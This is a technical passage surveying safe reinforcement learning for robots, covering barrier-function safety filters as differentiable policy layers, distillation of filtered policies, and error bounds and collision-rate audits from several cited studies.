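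Even an exact filter has no safe action when a robot is too close to an obstacle to brake in time. If the synthetic states spread head-on approaches evenly over distances up to 0.6 m and speeds up to 2 m/s, the robot cannot stop in time in nearly a fifth of them, even with the full 6 m/s² of braking. The slack variable still lets the filter return an action in these states, but the resulting label violates the barrier condition. On the states used for distillation, all of Gadipudi and colleagues' distilled policies for acceleration commands violated the condition by about 1.2 m/s² (root mean square), however closely they matched their labels.

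Labels in states where the network can no longer prevent a collision still have some use, since braking hard reduces the speed of impact, but they take up part of the network's capacity and training effort. Yoo and colleagues discard every example for which the teacher's program found no optimal solution, which leaves their network without a target in those states. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a safety filter from starting states chosen to be close to the filter's failures but still recoverable. It samples them from trajectories that ended in failure, which is only a heuristic, because identifying the recoverable states exactly would require a perfect filter.

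## Passing gradients through a projection or barrier layer

The methods so far use an external filter to supply penalties or labels, but the filter can also be the policy network's last layer. The earlier layers propose an action, the last layer corrects it, and training backpropagates through both steps. Training can then use exact gradients of the correction, whereas a policy trained behind an external filter must learn the correction's effects from rewards. However, for unsafe proposals the filter's derivative is zero in the direction that matters most for safety, and the policy still has to run the filter every time it acts.

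### The derivative of the filter

With the filter as a layer, the critic takes executed actions as input. To improve the policy at a state, the program computes the corrected action and the critic's gradient at that action, then uses the chain rule to pass the gradient back through the layer to the network's weights. This requires D, the filter's matrix of derivatives.

D follows from the conditions that every solution of the quadratic program satisfies. When the filter intervenes, the correction points along the constraint's gradient a, and the corrected action u lies on the limit:

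u − u_prop = μa

a·u = b

The number μ measures how hard the constraint pushes. In the running example, a is (−1, 0) and b is −1, so the proposal (5, 0.3) gives u = (1, 0.3) and μ = 4. If the proposal changes by a small amount du_prop, both equations must still hold:

du − du_prop = dμ a

a·du = 0

Taking the dot product of the first line with a gives dμ = −(a·du_prop) / ‖a‖², and substituting this back gives

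du = du_prop − (a·du_prop) a / ‖a‖²

The layer passes on the part of a change in the proposal that runs along the limit and removes the part that runs across it. In the example, D is [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. Changing the proposal from (5, 0.3) to (5.1, 0.3) raises μ to 4.1 and leaves the executed action at (1, 0.3). Changing it to (5, 0.4) instead moves the executed action to (1, 0.4).

Now suppose the critic's slope at (1, 0.3) is (−3, 1), so the estimated return falls by 3 for each extra metre per second towards the obstacle and rises by 1 for each extra metre per second upwards. The layer removes the first component, so the slope that reaches the policy is (0, 1). The critic has correctly estimated that the robot should slow down, but the policy receives no gradient in that direction. The proposed speed towards the obstacle stays at 5 m/s unless updates for other states change it, and the robot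 keeps driving at the limit.

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derive D for any number of constraints. If the constraints are linear, D = NNᵀ, where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions that the active constraints leave free. In the example, N is the single column (0, 1). If a second obstacle above the robot also limits the upward speed, no direction is free, so D is zero and the state contributes nothing to the update. A curved safe set also shrinks the gradient along the free directions. For example, if the top speed is 2 m/s in any direction, the allowed velocities form a disc, and for a proposal of 5 m/s the layer passes on only two-fifths of a small change perpendicular to the proposed velocity.

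Such layers date back to at least 2018, when Dalal and colleagues added one that corrected each of a policy's actions with a closed formula. The same year, Pham and colleagues' OptLayer used a differentiable quadratic program to handle several linear constraints at once. Emam and colleagues later built the layer from barrier conditions, as did BarrierNet, which also let the network set the gain. In the running example, the limit is αh, so with h = 0.5 a critic slope of −3 with respect to the action becomes −1.5 with respect to the gain α. The network can then learn to slow the robot down by lowering the gain, even though no gradient reaches the proposal.

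### Leaving the derivative out

A program could skip D and apply the critic's gradient at the executed action directly to the proposed action. Gros and colleagues show that this generally gives a biased gradient, which does not point in the direction that raises the return of the policy and filter together.

If the designer plans to remove the filter, the biased gradient may be better or worse than the correct one. In the example, it applies (−3, 1) in full and pulls the proposal back from 5 m/s towards the limit, as the designer wants. But if the robot gets more reward by driving faster, the critic's slope at the limit points towards the obstacle. The biased gradient then keeps raising the proposed speed at every update, because the executed action and the slope there stay the same. The correct gradient has no component across the limit in either case, because the return with the filter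 running doesn't depend on how far beyond the limit a proposal lies.

### Filter in the environment or in the policy

In a paper subtitled *Safeguard the policy or the environment?*, Markgraf and colleagues compare placing the filter in the environment with placing it in the policy, in theory and in experiments. When the filter is in the environment, the learning algorithm treats the proposed action as the policy's action and never differentiates the filter, whereas when the filter is in the policy, the corrected action is the policy's action.

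They first prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. In both cases, the network proposes an action based on the state, the filter corrects it, and the environment returns a reward and the next state, so a given network earns the same return. Every safe policy is also available in both cases, since the filter leaves safe actions unchanged. The theorem describes the optimum, which learning algorithms for continuous actions rarely reach.

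Some algorithms make identical updates whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. Like PPO, advantage actor-critic (A2C) compares the outcome of each randomly drawn proposed action with its critic's prediction for the state, and neither the outcome nor the prediction depends on that choice.

If the filter is treated as part of the policy, the policy's action is the corrected one, and its probability is hard to handle because the filter concentrates probability on the limit. For example, if the limit is 1 m/s and the proposed rightward speed is drawn from a normal distribution centred on 1 m/s, half of all samples become exactly 1 m/s, so the corrected speed has no usable probability density there. Gros and colleagues prove that the update can use the probability of the original proposal instead and still get an unbiased gradient. The update is then the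 same as when the filter is treated as part of the environment, and neither requires differentiating the filter.

Aliasing still affects such policies. If the bell curve is centred on 5 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, practically every sample leads to the same executed speed, so the outcomes provide no basis for favouring slower samples. If the centre is 1.2 m/s, about one sample in six falls below the limit and leads to a different outcome, which the update can learn from. Markgraf and colleagues prove their results only for algorithms that follow directly from the basic policy gradient formulas, which excludes PPO and soft actor-critic.

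A deterministic policy, which returns one fixed action per state, learns differently depending on where the filter is. If the filter is in the environment, a perfectly accurate critic doesn't push the policy back towards the limit, but an imperfect one may. If the filter is a layer, the critic's slope at the executed action is informative, but D removes the part that runs across the limit in every update. To show the effect, Markgraf and colleagues applied 50 updates to a single action in the obstacle task, and the action got stuck in a corner of the safe set when the filter was a layer.

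### Repairing the layer

A penalty in the reward does not solve this problem. The critic takes the executed action as input, so its gradient can reach the proposal only through D. A fix needs a gradient path to the proposal that bypasses the layer.

The per-step gap loss does this because its gradient acts on the proposal directly. Markgraf and colleagues propose the penalty critic as an alternative. This is a second network, Q_pen, that takes the state x and the proposal u and estimates the sum of present and future penalties. Its training target is

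w ‖u − Φ(u)‖² + γ Q_pen(x′, u′)

where Φ(u) is the corrected action, γ the discount factor, and x′ and u′ the next state and proposal. The policy then moves its proposal in the direction

Dᵀ ∇Q_task(x, Φ(u)) − ∇Q_pen(x, u)

At (5, 0.3), the first term is (0, 1), as before. The penalty on the current correction adds −8w to the rightward component, so the proposal moves back towards the limit. The penalty critic also includes later corrections, so it can push a proposal further into the safe set, whereas the per-step loss pushes it only as far as the boundary.

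The table gives the results of the deterministic algorithm, TD3, on the four simulated tasks. Each cell shows the average return in test episodes, where higher (less negative) is better, and the average number of filter interventions per episode. Each number comes from seven training runs tested on ten random seeds. Each repaired method uses whichever of four penalty weights gave the highest return.

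| Task | Filter in environment | Filter in environment, reward penalty | Layer | Layer, per-step loss | Layer, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 / 0 | −13.2 / 0 | −10.5 / 4 | −8.1 / 1 | −7.5 / 17 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 / 194 | −42.8 / 46 | −66.3 / 200 | −49.3 / 193 | −44.3 / 135 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 / 84 | −32.7 / 80 | −51.3 / 82 | −26.1 / 44 | −31.0 / 43 |
| Indoor temperature | −16.1 / 17 | −18.7 / 3 | −26.5 / 23 | −13.6 / 16 | −12.6 / 12 |

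The unrepaired layer does clearly worse than the filter in the environment on every task except the pendulum, partly because several training runs never converged. With a repair, the layer has the highest return in three tasks and close to the highest in the fourth. Markgraf and colleagues report that on each task at least one repaired layer performs as well as, or significantly better than, the filter in the environment with a reward penalty.

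That comparison somewhat favours the layer, because it gets two repairs at four weights each while the other arrangement gets one. The returns also vary a lot between episodes, with a standard deviation of about 20 in the obstacle task. The per-step-loss figures for indoor temperature are identical to those in the published results for A2C, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

Training with the layer is also slower. Over 10,000 training steps, it took about 3.6 times as long as training with the filter in the environment on the obstacle task, 6 times as long on the pendulum and 12 times as long on the other two tasks. A filter in the environment solves one optimization problem per step of experience, while the layer has to solve and differentiate one for every state in every training batch. The slowdown is smallest on the obstacle task because its filter only checks whether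 one action lies in a given set, while the others check that a whole set of possible next states stays within the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues used a general-purpose solver and expect newer ones to narrow the gap. If the filter has a closed form, D can be computed with a line of arithmetic, so the extra time should be small.

### Mappings that keep the gradient alive

Mapping each action to the closest safe one suits a filter that should interfere as little as possible. But a policy that trains with the layer in place can adapt to other mappings, as Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*. Several alternatives move actions towards a central point of the safe set.

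α-projection moves an unsafe proposal straight towards the centre until it reaches the safe set, and leaves safe proposals alone. In the example, suppose the network can propose speeds from −5 to 5 m/s in each direction. The safe rightward speeds then run from −5 to 1 m/s, and the centre of the safe set is (−2, 0). The proposal (2, 0.3) becomes (1, 0.23) and (5, 0.3) becomes (1, 0.13), so the two no longer have identical outcomes.

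This only partly solves the problem. Every unsafe proposal still ends up on the boundary, where the executed rightward speed is 1 m/s whatever the network proposes, so the −3 in the critic's slope is still lost. At (5, 0.3), a critic slope of (−3, 1) reaches the policy as (−0.02, 0.43). The small leftward component comes entirely from the upward part of the slope, and it would point towards the obstacle if that part were negative.

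Radial squashing and the ray mask shrink the whole range of proposals into the safe set. The ray mask scales them proportionally, so the most extreme proposal lands exactly on the boundary. Radial squashing uses tanh, which flattens out towards the boundary without reaching it. The table shows the rightward speed the robot executes if the upward speed is zero, with the slope of the mapping in brackets.

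| Proposed speed | Closest point or α-projection | Ray mask | Radial squashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 (1) | −1.14 (0.43) | −0.25 (0.66) |
| 2 m/s | 1 (0) | −0.29 (0.43) | 0.61 (0.24) |
| 5 m/s | 1 (0) | 1 (0.43) | 0.94 (0.04) |

With the ray mask, the critic's slope of −3 becomes −1.29 at any of these proposals. However, the mask also changes safe proposals. When the network proposes standing still, the robot reverses at more than a metre per second, so the network has to learn to compensate.

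Kasaura and colleagues compared these mappings on simulated robots from two standard collections, with several types of action limits. α-projection and radial squashing performed competitively with earlier methods and needed less computation. Layers that differentiate the closest-point projection could be slow and did not outperform the simplest baseline, which leaves the filter in the environment and trains the critic on proposals. Markgraf and colleagues later obtained consistent results for layers without a repair.

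One method in the benchmark, neural Frank-Wolfe policy optimisation, does not use D. It finds the safe action that lies furthest in the direction of the critic's slope, takes a small step from the policy's action towards it, ensures that the result is safe, and fits the policy to that result by regression. For a policy already at the limit, (1, 0.3), a slope of (−3, 1) and speeds of at most 2 m/s in each direction, the furthest safe action is (−2, 2). Moving one-tenth of the way there gives the target (0.7, 0.47). The target can lie strictly inside the safe set if the critic favours a slower speed. Of the methods in this section, this one is closest to imitating the filter, and it trains the network's own output towards safe actions.

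### Layers in a differentiable simulator

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) combines safety layers with an algorithm that differentiates the simulator. The algorithm directly computes how each action changes the rewards over a short stretch of simulated time, and a critic estimates the value of what follows. A safety layer that blocks gradients interferes with training, because every gradient has to pass through the layer to reach the policy.

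Closest-point projection and the ray mask were tested on a pendulum, a quadrotor, and a building's battery and heat pump, with ten training runs each. Runs that did not converge are counted as failed and left out of the average return.

| Training | Pendulum: failed runs | Quadrotor: return | Energy: return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1 of 10 | −157 | −114,164 |
| Closest-point layer | 2 of 10 | −333 | −89,167 |
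| Ray mask layer | 0 of 10 | −251 | −8,793 |

All the pendulum runs that converged reached a return of −8. The pendulum's action has only one component, so the closest-point layer zeroes the whole gradient when a proposed action is unsafe, and the policy can stay stuck indefinitely. Both layers hurt performance on the quadrotor. The ray mask did better than the closest-point layer on average, but their confidence intervals overlap.

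The energy task is a poor guide to how good the layers are, because PPO does badly on it even without a safeguard, scoring −2,739. Walter and colleagues suggest that the safeguards helped on this task by damping noisy gradients.

Adding the squared gap to the policy loss made the closest-point layer perform as well as unsafeguarded training, although one pendulum run still failed. A ray mask that approaches the boundary along a tanh curve, combined with the gap loss, gave the best safeguarded result on the quadrotor, and all its runs converged.

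Another variant keeps the ray mask but treats its derivative as the identity matrix, so the critic's gradient passes through unchanged. This closed the gap to unsafeguarded training on the quadrotor, where the best action is usually safe. But two runs failed on the pendulum, one on the quadrotor and two on the energy task. Some of the highest-reward actions in the energy task are unsafe, so the unchanged gradient can point the wrong way. On the pendulum, the closest-point layer made training about five times slower, and the ray mask made it about ten times slower.

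### Cutting the layer off

Passing gradients through the layer may produce a better policy, but if the layer stays in the deployed controller, all the reasons for wanting to remove the filter remain.

None of these studies was designed to remove the projection or barrier layer. Gros and colleagues keep the projection on throughout their simulated example. Markgraf and colleagues count the filter's interventions alongside the test returns, which implies that the filter was running. Walter and colleagues include the safeguard in training because it will also restrict the deployed policy, and the robots in Kasaura and colleagues' benchmark execute only mapped actions. The returns therefore measure the performance of the network and the layer together.

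Some layers cannot be removed at deployment because the policy is trained to depend on them. The ray mask, for example, converts a proposal of 5 m/s into a speed of 1 m/s when that is the safe limit, so even a perfectly trained network will output 5 m/s whenever the limit is the best speed. Without the mask, the robot drives into the obstacle at full speed. Radial squashing has the same flaw. In a BarrierNet-style layer, part of what the network has learned is in the gain and is lost when the layer is removed. The mappings that best preserve the gradient are therefore the least suitable for deployment without a filter.

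Closest-point projection and α-projection leave safe proposals unchanged, so they can be removed if the network has learned to propose safe actions. However, the correct gradient through a closest-point layer does not push the network toward safe proposals. Yang and colleagues' filter-only policy failed in most of its tests once they removed the filter, and a policy trained through a bare layer would probably do no better. In Markgraf and colleagues' results table, policies trained through the bare layer need at least as many interventions as those trained with the filter in the environment, apart from a small difference in the obstacle task.

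The repairs improve returns but can still leave the policy reliant on the filter. On the quadrotor, the per-step loss improves the layer's return from −66 to −49, yet the filter still intervenes about 193 times per episode. Across all the weights that Markgraf and colleagues tried, the lowest intervention count for a repaired layer was 1 on the pendulum, 135 on the quadrotor and 9 in the temperature task. The plain reward penalty, with no gradient through the filter, reached 0, 46 and 0. The layer needed fewer interventions only in the obstacle task, with 39 compared with 80. For a designer who wants to remove the filter, the reward penalty, which is also simpler and faster, looks better in three of the four tasks.

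A count of zero interventions is useful evidence, because if the filter changed nothing during an episode, the policy would have behaved identically without it. But the count covers only the episodes tested, and reaching zero can lower the return. On the pendulum, the reward penalty reached zero interventions at a weight of 2, where the return was −45.5, compared with −11.5 for no penalty. In the temperature task, zero interventions came with a return of −20.9 at best, compared with −16.1. The one exception is A2C with the penalty critic in the temperature task, which reached zero interventions with a slightly better return than unpenalised training. By Markgraf and colleagues' argument, the reward penalty should have produced the same policies there, but it left between two and five interventions per episode at the same weights, so the result needs checking.

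Counts above zero are harder to interpret because they ignore the size of each correction. A policy that exceeds the limit by a millimetre per second at every step has the highest possible count but might be safe with a small margin, while a policy that needs one large correction per episode might crash every time. In the obstacle task, A2C with a reward penalty of weight 1 or 2 needed 100 interventions in every test episode, presumably one per step, compared with 57 without a penalty. The squared penalty grows with the size of the corrections, so it may have produced many tiny ones. But returns also fell from about −19 to −50 or worse, and it is impossible to tell from the counts alone whether those policies were close to safe.

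## Bounding unsafe behaviour from the distillation error

Gadipudi and colleagues measure how large the policy's errors are, rather than counting interventions. They prove that the distillation loss limits how far a robot without a filter can go past its safety boundary. The proof uses the loss to bound the policy's distance from its labels, that distance to bound the CBF residual, and the residual to bound the barrier function h.

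### From the loss to the residual

The label error e is the distance ‖π − y‖ between the policy's action and its label y, the filtered action of the reference controller. It covers the whole team, so it is the square root of the sum of the robots' squared errors. The distillation loss L averages the same squared errors over the robots, after dividing every action by the largest allowed action u_max. With n robots, none of which has reached its goal yet,

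average of e² = n u_max² L

This only changes the units. L was 0.012 for a group of policies trained with five robots and a top speed of 2 m/s, so the average of e² is 5 × 4 × 0.012 = 0.24 and the root-mean-square label error is 0.49 m/s.

Write ν for the residual, the policy's shortfall against the barrier condition a·u ≥ b (with a = ∇h and b = −αh, as before). The label itself may miss the condition by some amount ε. Then

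ν ≤ ‖a‖ e + ε

To prove this, split the policy's shortfall in two:

b − a·π = (b − a·y) + a·(y − π)

The first bracket is at most ε. The other term is a dot product, so it is at most ‖a‖ e, the product of the two vectors' lengths. The length ‖a‖ is 1 for an obstacle or a wall and √2 for a pair of robots, because a pair constraint involves both robots' actions. For velocity-controlled robots, ε is zero everywhere in the safe set, since the filter always has a solution there. The proof holds for any reference controller, regardless of what the policy observes.

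In the running example, with a limit of 1 m/s and the goal directly behind the obstacle, the label is (1, 0.89).

| Policy's action | Label error | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.89) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0.84 m/s | 0 |
| (1.2, 0.3) | 0.62 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| (1.62, 0.89) | 0.62 m/s | 0.62 m/s |

The residual equals the label error only if the whole error points toward the obstacle. Driving too slowly or choosing a different sideways speed raises the label error without breaking the condition. The other robots' errors also count towards e but don't affect this robot's distance to the obstacle. For the five-robot policies, the root-mean-square residual was about 0.05 m/s, a tenth of the label error.

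### From the residual to the barrier

A robot that commands its velocity moves by Δt π in one step of length Δt. Because distance barriers are convex,

h_next ≥ h + Δt a·π

By the definition of the residual, a·π is at least −αh − ν. With s = αΔt, the share of h that the condition lets the robot use up in one step, this gives

h_next ≥ (1 − s) h − Δt ν

Applying the inequality again and again from the start of the episode gives

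h_t ≥ (1 − s)ᵗ h_0 − Δt [ν_{t−1} + (1 − s) ν_{t−2} + (1 − s)² ν_{t−3} + …]

If the robot starts in the safe set, the first term is not negative. If no residual exceeds ν_max, the bracket is at most ν_max (1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + …) = ν_max / s. Therefore, at every step,

h_t ≥ −ν_max / α

In the running example, a policy that outputs (1.2, 0.3) has a residual of 0.2 m/s. If the residual never exceeds 0.2 m/s, h never drops below −0.2/2 = −0.1 m. So if the designer measures h from a line 15 cm in front of the obstacle, the robot stays at least 5 cm from the obstacle. In general, a robot with margin ρ does not collide as long as its residual stays below αρ, which is 0.3 m/s here.

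A robot that always drives 0.2 m/s too fast reaches this limit and stops 10 cm past the line. The bound therefore assumes that the policy has roughly learned to retreat when it is past the line.

### Why the errors fade

In the running example, driving 0.2 m/s too fast for one step brings the robot 1 cm too close. Each later step multiplies that centimetre by 0.9, so after ten steps only 3.5 mm of it remains in the bound. Without this factor, 1,000 such steps would add up to 10 m instead of 10 cm. The factor comes from the barrier condition, which tightens the speed limit on later steps after an early mistake.

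Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that a robot uses up its margin only after a sustained run of large residuals. For their velocity filter, which has a gain of 3 and an obstacle margin of 7.5 cm, the table shows how long a constant residual takes to use up that margin if the robot starts at h = 0 and heads straight for the obstacle.

| Residual | Control steps until contact |
|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | never |
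| 0.3 m/s | 9 |
| 0.5 m/s | 4 |
| 1 m/s | 2 |
| 2 m/s | 1 |

At top speed, one step of 0.05 s covers 10 cm, so a single bad action is enough.

Kolathaya and Ames (2018) studied the effect of bounded errors earlier, in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*. They show when a safe controller with a disturbance added to its commands still keeps the system in a slightly larger set, whose size depends on the disturbance. The argument above applies the same idea in discrete time, with the policy's error as the disturbance. Not every safe controller is robust in this way. In their example, the system dx/dt = −x + x²u must keep x at or below 2. The command u = 0 is safe, but if a constant error of 1 is added when x = 2, x grows without limit, because the effect of the error grows with x². That cannot happen with distances and velocity commands, where an error of 1 m/s changes an obstacle's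 dh/dt by at most 1 m/s wherever the robot is.

The result seems to contradict the analysis of imitation by Ross and colleagues, in which mistakes can grow with the square of the episode's length. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a policy's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the episode's length, even when disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic. In the systems they construct, this happens to any smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from the recordings. The recordings fit two different systems, so the learner cannot tell which one it has, and imitating the expert closely destabilises one of them. In a simulation of such a system, policies that learned from the expert ended up doing worse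 than sending zero or random commands.

Their learner has no model of how the system responds to commands and cannot consult the expert again, whereas the distillation program has both the motion model and the barrier and can query the filter in any state. More importantly, the barrier bound assumes that the residual is small in the states the robot reaches, while in the counterexamples the error is small only in the expert's states. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain imitation avoids the exponential growth if the expert keeps the system stable and its recorded states are spread widely enough. The difficulty is therefore now in choosing the training states.

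### The coverage assumption

A robot can only leave the safe set by crossing its boundary, so one way to guarantee small errors in the states that matter is to sample that boundary densely. Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, prove that a network trained this way keeps the system in an enlarged safe set. The proof requires a teacher that tolerates disturbances, a limit on the network's error at the sampled points, and a limit on how fast its output can change between them. The method worked in simulation for a pendulum and a car, both controlled from camera images. But Cosner and colleagues acknowledge that the exact limits on the rate of change may be impractical to find, and for the car they chose settings that were probably too weak for the theorem. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with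 the number of state variables. The pendulum has two and the car three, while five robots on a floor have ten position coordinates.

Gadipudi and colleagues need no grid and no limit on the network's rate of change. In exchange, they assume coverage. There must be a constant C ≥ 1 such that, at every step of an episode and for every set of states E,

probability that the deployed robots are in E ≤ C × probability that the distillation program samples E

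For example, if 2% of the sampled states show two robots within 20 cm of each other, and the deployed robots are that close 10% of the time, C must be at least 5. If the deployed robots reach a kind of state the program never samples, no finite C exists. The program mixes recorded states with artificial near-collision states, which should keep C small for these dangerous states.

With this assumption, the chance that a robot has used up its margin ρ at any given step is bounded:

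Pr(h_t < −ρ) ≤ C × (average of ν² over the distillation states) / (αρ)²

The proof defines S as the sum of fading residuals multiplied by Δt. Since h_t ≥ −S, a collision requires S to exceed ρ. The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, and by the coverage assumption each residual's root mean square is at most √C times its root mean square on the distillation states. The fading factors add up to 1/s, so the root mean square of S is at most √C/α times the root mean square on the distillation states. By Markov's inequality, the chance that S exceeds ρ is at most the average of S² divided by ρ². Multiplying this bound by the number of steps gives a bound for a whole episode.

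### The size of the bound

Gadipudi and colleagues don't work out how large this bound is, but it can be calculated from their figures. With a gain of 3 and an obstacle margin of 0.075 m, αρ is 0.225 m/s. The five-robot policies had a root-mean-square residual of about 0.05 m/s on the distillation states. With C = 1, the chance that a given robot touches a given obstacle at a given step is at most (0.05/0.225)², or 4.9%.

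An episode has up to 1,000 steps, which makes the episode bound 49. This bound is vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 1. Lowering it to 1% would require reducing the residual to about 0.7 mm/s, a seventieth of its present value. The bound would still cover only one robot and one obstacle, and five robots among four obstacles make 20 such pairs.

The bound is even weaker for a designer who knows only the loss, because they have to use the label error, which is ten times the measured residual. The bound for a single step is then (0.49/0.225)², or about 4.7. Gadipudi and colleagues write that the training loss "certifies the safety of the filter-free policy". The inequality is correct, but it doesn't certify safety at these values.

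The bound is loose partly because Markov's inequality uses only the mean squared error, so it has to allow for the worst case, in which all the error falls in rare, large bursts. Multiplying by the number of steps loosens it further, because this treats neighbouring steps as separate chances to crash.

*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) directly bounds the probability of unsafe behaviour over the whole run for systems with random disturbances, using an inequality that takes their variance into account. Its barrier version requires the next h to be, on average, at least a fixed share of the present one. This condition is harder to meet with a policy's errors than with random disturbances, since a policy that drives too fast in some state does so every time. The bound also depends on that share raised to the power of the number of steps. With a gain of 3 the share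 is 0.85, and 0.85 to the power 1,000 is practically zero, so the bound returns to 1.

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, design a planning controller that tolerates any command error up to a chosen size, train a network to copy it, and let the network control the system from random starting states. A run passes only if the error stays within the tolerance at every state. The share of passing runs gives a statistical guarantee for whole runs, without averaging errors or multiplying by the number of steps. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) builds on this idea and proposes a training process that meets a chosen error bound by design, so that no check is needed afterwards. For a distilled policy, the equivalent of the share of passing runs would be the share of episodes in which every residual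 stays below αρ, since such episodes cannot contain a collision.

### The audit of 75 policies

Gadipudi and colleagues checked the chain on 75 trained policies, of which 21 command velocity and 54 acceleration. For each policy, they rebuilt the distillation states, labelled them with the training filter, and ran 100 episodes without the filter, recording the label error, the residual and h at every step.

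The bound on the residual held in all 68 million cases evaluated, and the one-step bound on h held in all 28 million. The velocity-controlled policies had 724 collisions, and before each one the sum of fading residuals had exceeded the margin, as the theorem requires. Since the simulated robots move exactly as the proofs assume, these results mainly confirm that the proofs and the code contain no mistakes, and they are not evidence that the bounds are tight.

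The rank correlations are more informative. A rank correlation is 1 if ranking the policies by either measure gives the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Among the 21 velocity-controlled policies, it was 0.97 between the loss and the label error, 0.98 between the label error and the residual on the distillation states, and 0.88 between that residual and the collision rate. Between the loss and the collision rate, it was 0.86.

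The table lists some of the velocity-controlled policies. The loss is computed on the distillation states, and the label error and residual are root mean squares over the states the robots visited without a filter.

| Policy | Robots / obstacles | Loss | Label error (m/s) | Residual (m/s) | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, local sensing | 5 / 4 | 0.012 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.7% |
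| The same policies in a larger team | 16 / 2 | 0.012 | 1.70 | 0.17 | 16.3% |
| Distilled, whole scene visible | 5 / 4 | 0.060 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 4.3% |
| Distilled, whole scene visible | 8 / 4 | 0.083 | 1.46 | 0.13 | 10.7% |
| Soft actor-critic only (one run) | 3 / 4 | 0.938 | 3.47 | 0.13 | 100% |
| CBF-RL (one run) | 3 / 4 | 1.459 | 3.39 | 0.04 | 22.0% |

The losses differ by a factor of more than 100, which makes high correlations easier to reach. These correlations show that the loss separates well-distilled policies from policies that never saw the filter's labels, but they are weaker evidence that it can be used to choose between two good ones. Among the acceleration-controlled policies, those trained by distillation alone had a loss of 0.026 and those trained with the full method had a loss of 0.032. With 16 robots, the audit found collisions in 0.7% of episodes for distillation alone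 and 7.7% for the full method.

The loss can also rank policies wrongly on safety. CBF-RL had a higher loss than soft actor-critic but far fewer collisions. Its robots hardly ever reached their goals in this scene. A robot that hangs back is in no danger, but its loss is high because its actions differ greatly from labels that move it toward the goal.

### A loss that cannot register a crowd

When the five-robot policies controlled 16 robots, the label error in use rose from 0.40 to 1.70 m/s, and the share of episodes with a collision rose from 0.7% to 16.3%. The loss stayed at 0.012 because it is an average over the distillation states, which still contained five robots and four obstacles.

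Some of the rise in the label error comes from how it is defined. The error adds up over the team, so it would grow by a factor of √(16/5), or 1.8, even if the error per robot stayed the same. Dividing by the square root of the team size gives 0.18 m/s per robot in the small team and 0.43 m/s in the large one, so each robot's actions were about 2.4 times as far from the filter's in the large team. The residual grew from 0.05 to 0.17 m/s, which means that C rose from near 1 to roughly 12.

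Gadipudi and colleagues measured C on the training scenes as the smallest value that satisfies the bound on the average squared residual over stretches of 50 steps. For their velocity-controlled policies, it was at most 0.83 for obstacles and walls and up to 8 for pairs of robots. Pairs have a wider margin of 0.2 m, so even C = 8 gives a per-step bound of only 5.6% at a residual of 0.05 m/s. But measuring C requires running the policy without the filter, so it can't be known in advance for a team or building that nobody has simulated, and once designers have those runs, they can count the collisions directly. C is still useful for diagnosis because it shows which constraints the distillation states represent badly.

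A small residual in the deployed states doesn't guarantee few collisions. CBF-RL had the lowest deployed residual in the table, 0.04 m/s, but collided in 22% of episodes, while distilled policies with a residual of 0.05 m/s collided in 0.7% or 4.3%. Soft actor-critic and the distilled policies for eight robots both had a residual of 0.13 m/s, but their collision rates were 100% and 10.7%, respectively.

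A short burst of large residuals can cause a crash while barely raising the root mean square. Suppose a robot obeys the condition for 996 steps and then, starting at h = 0, drives 0.5 m/s too fast for four steps. It hits the obstacle, as the table of constant residuals shows, yet its root-mean-square residual over the 1,000 steps is only √(4 × 0.25/1,000), or 0.03 m/s. A policy could crash this way in every episode and still have a lower root mean square than any policy in the audit. The largest residual in an episode is a better measure, and the fading sum is better still.

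The rule limiting each robot to half of the allowed closing speed also has a tolerance. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that no two robots collide if each exceeds its half by less than ½αρ, where ρ is the pair margin. This tolerance is 0.3 m/s at their settings. The result still holds with a sensing range of 2.5 m, because at that distance each robot's half of the limit is at least 3 m/s, and robots can move at most 2.83 m/s, even diagonally.

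### Robots that command acceleration

The full chain, including the collision probability, covers only robots that command their velocity. The large-team results up to twenty robots and all the quadrotor flights used acceleration commands. For those, the bound on the residual still holds, though ε is no longer zero, and in some of the artificial states, where no braking could prevent a collision, it is large. The bound on h gains an extra term for the time between control steps:

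h_t ≥ −ν_max / (α₁α₂(1 + α₁Δt)) − Γ

α₁ and α₂ are the two gains of the second-order condition, 2 and 4 in the experiments. The term Γ shrinks with the time step. It arises because the direction away from a round obstacle turns as the robot passes it. The second-order condition credits the robot for this turning and lets it accelerate inwards accordingly, but the controller computes the credit only once per step.

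In a simulation with a deliberately bad sideways approach, Gadipudi and colleagues found that this effect alone used up 8 to 10 cm of a 10 cm margin, while straight approaches used none. The formula for Γ with their settings (again, not their calculation) gives about 9 cm for a robot moving at 1 m/s near the smallest obstacle, and about 44 cm at 2 m/s. At high speed the theorem therefore gives no guarantee, even for a policy with no residual, and they rely on measured collision rates for these robots. A shorter control step would shrink the term, but the policy would have to run more often.

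The proofs also assume that the robot moves exactly as commanded. The quadrotors followed their set points to within 2.4 cm in 95% of measurements. Because the arena was scaled down, that error corresponds to 6.4 cm in simulation, nearly two-thirds of the margin. The bound on h does not account for this error, which is one reason the obstacles in the policy's input are oversized.

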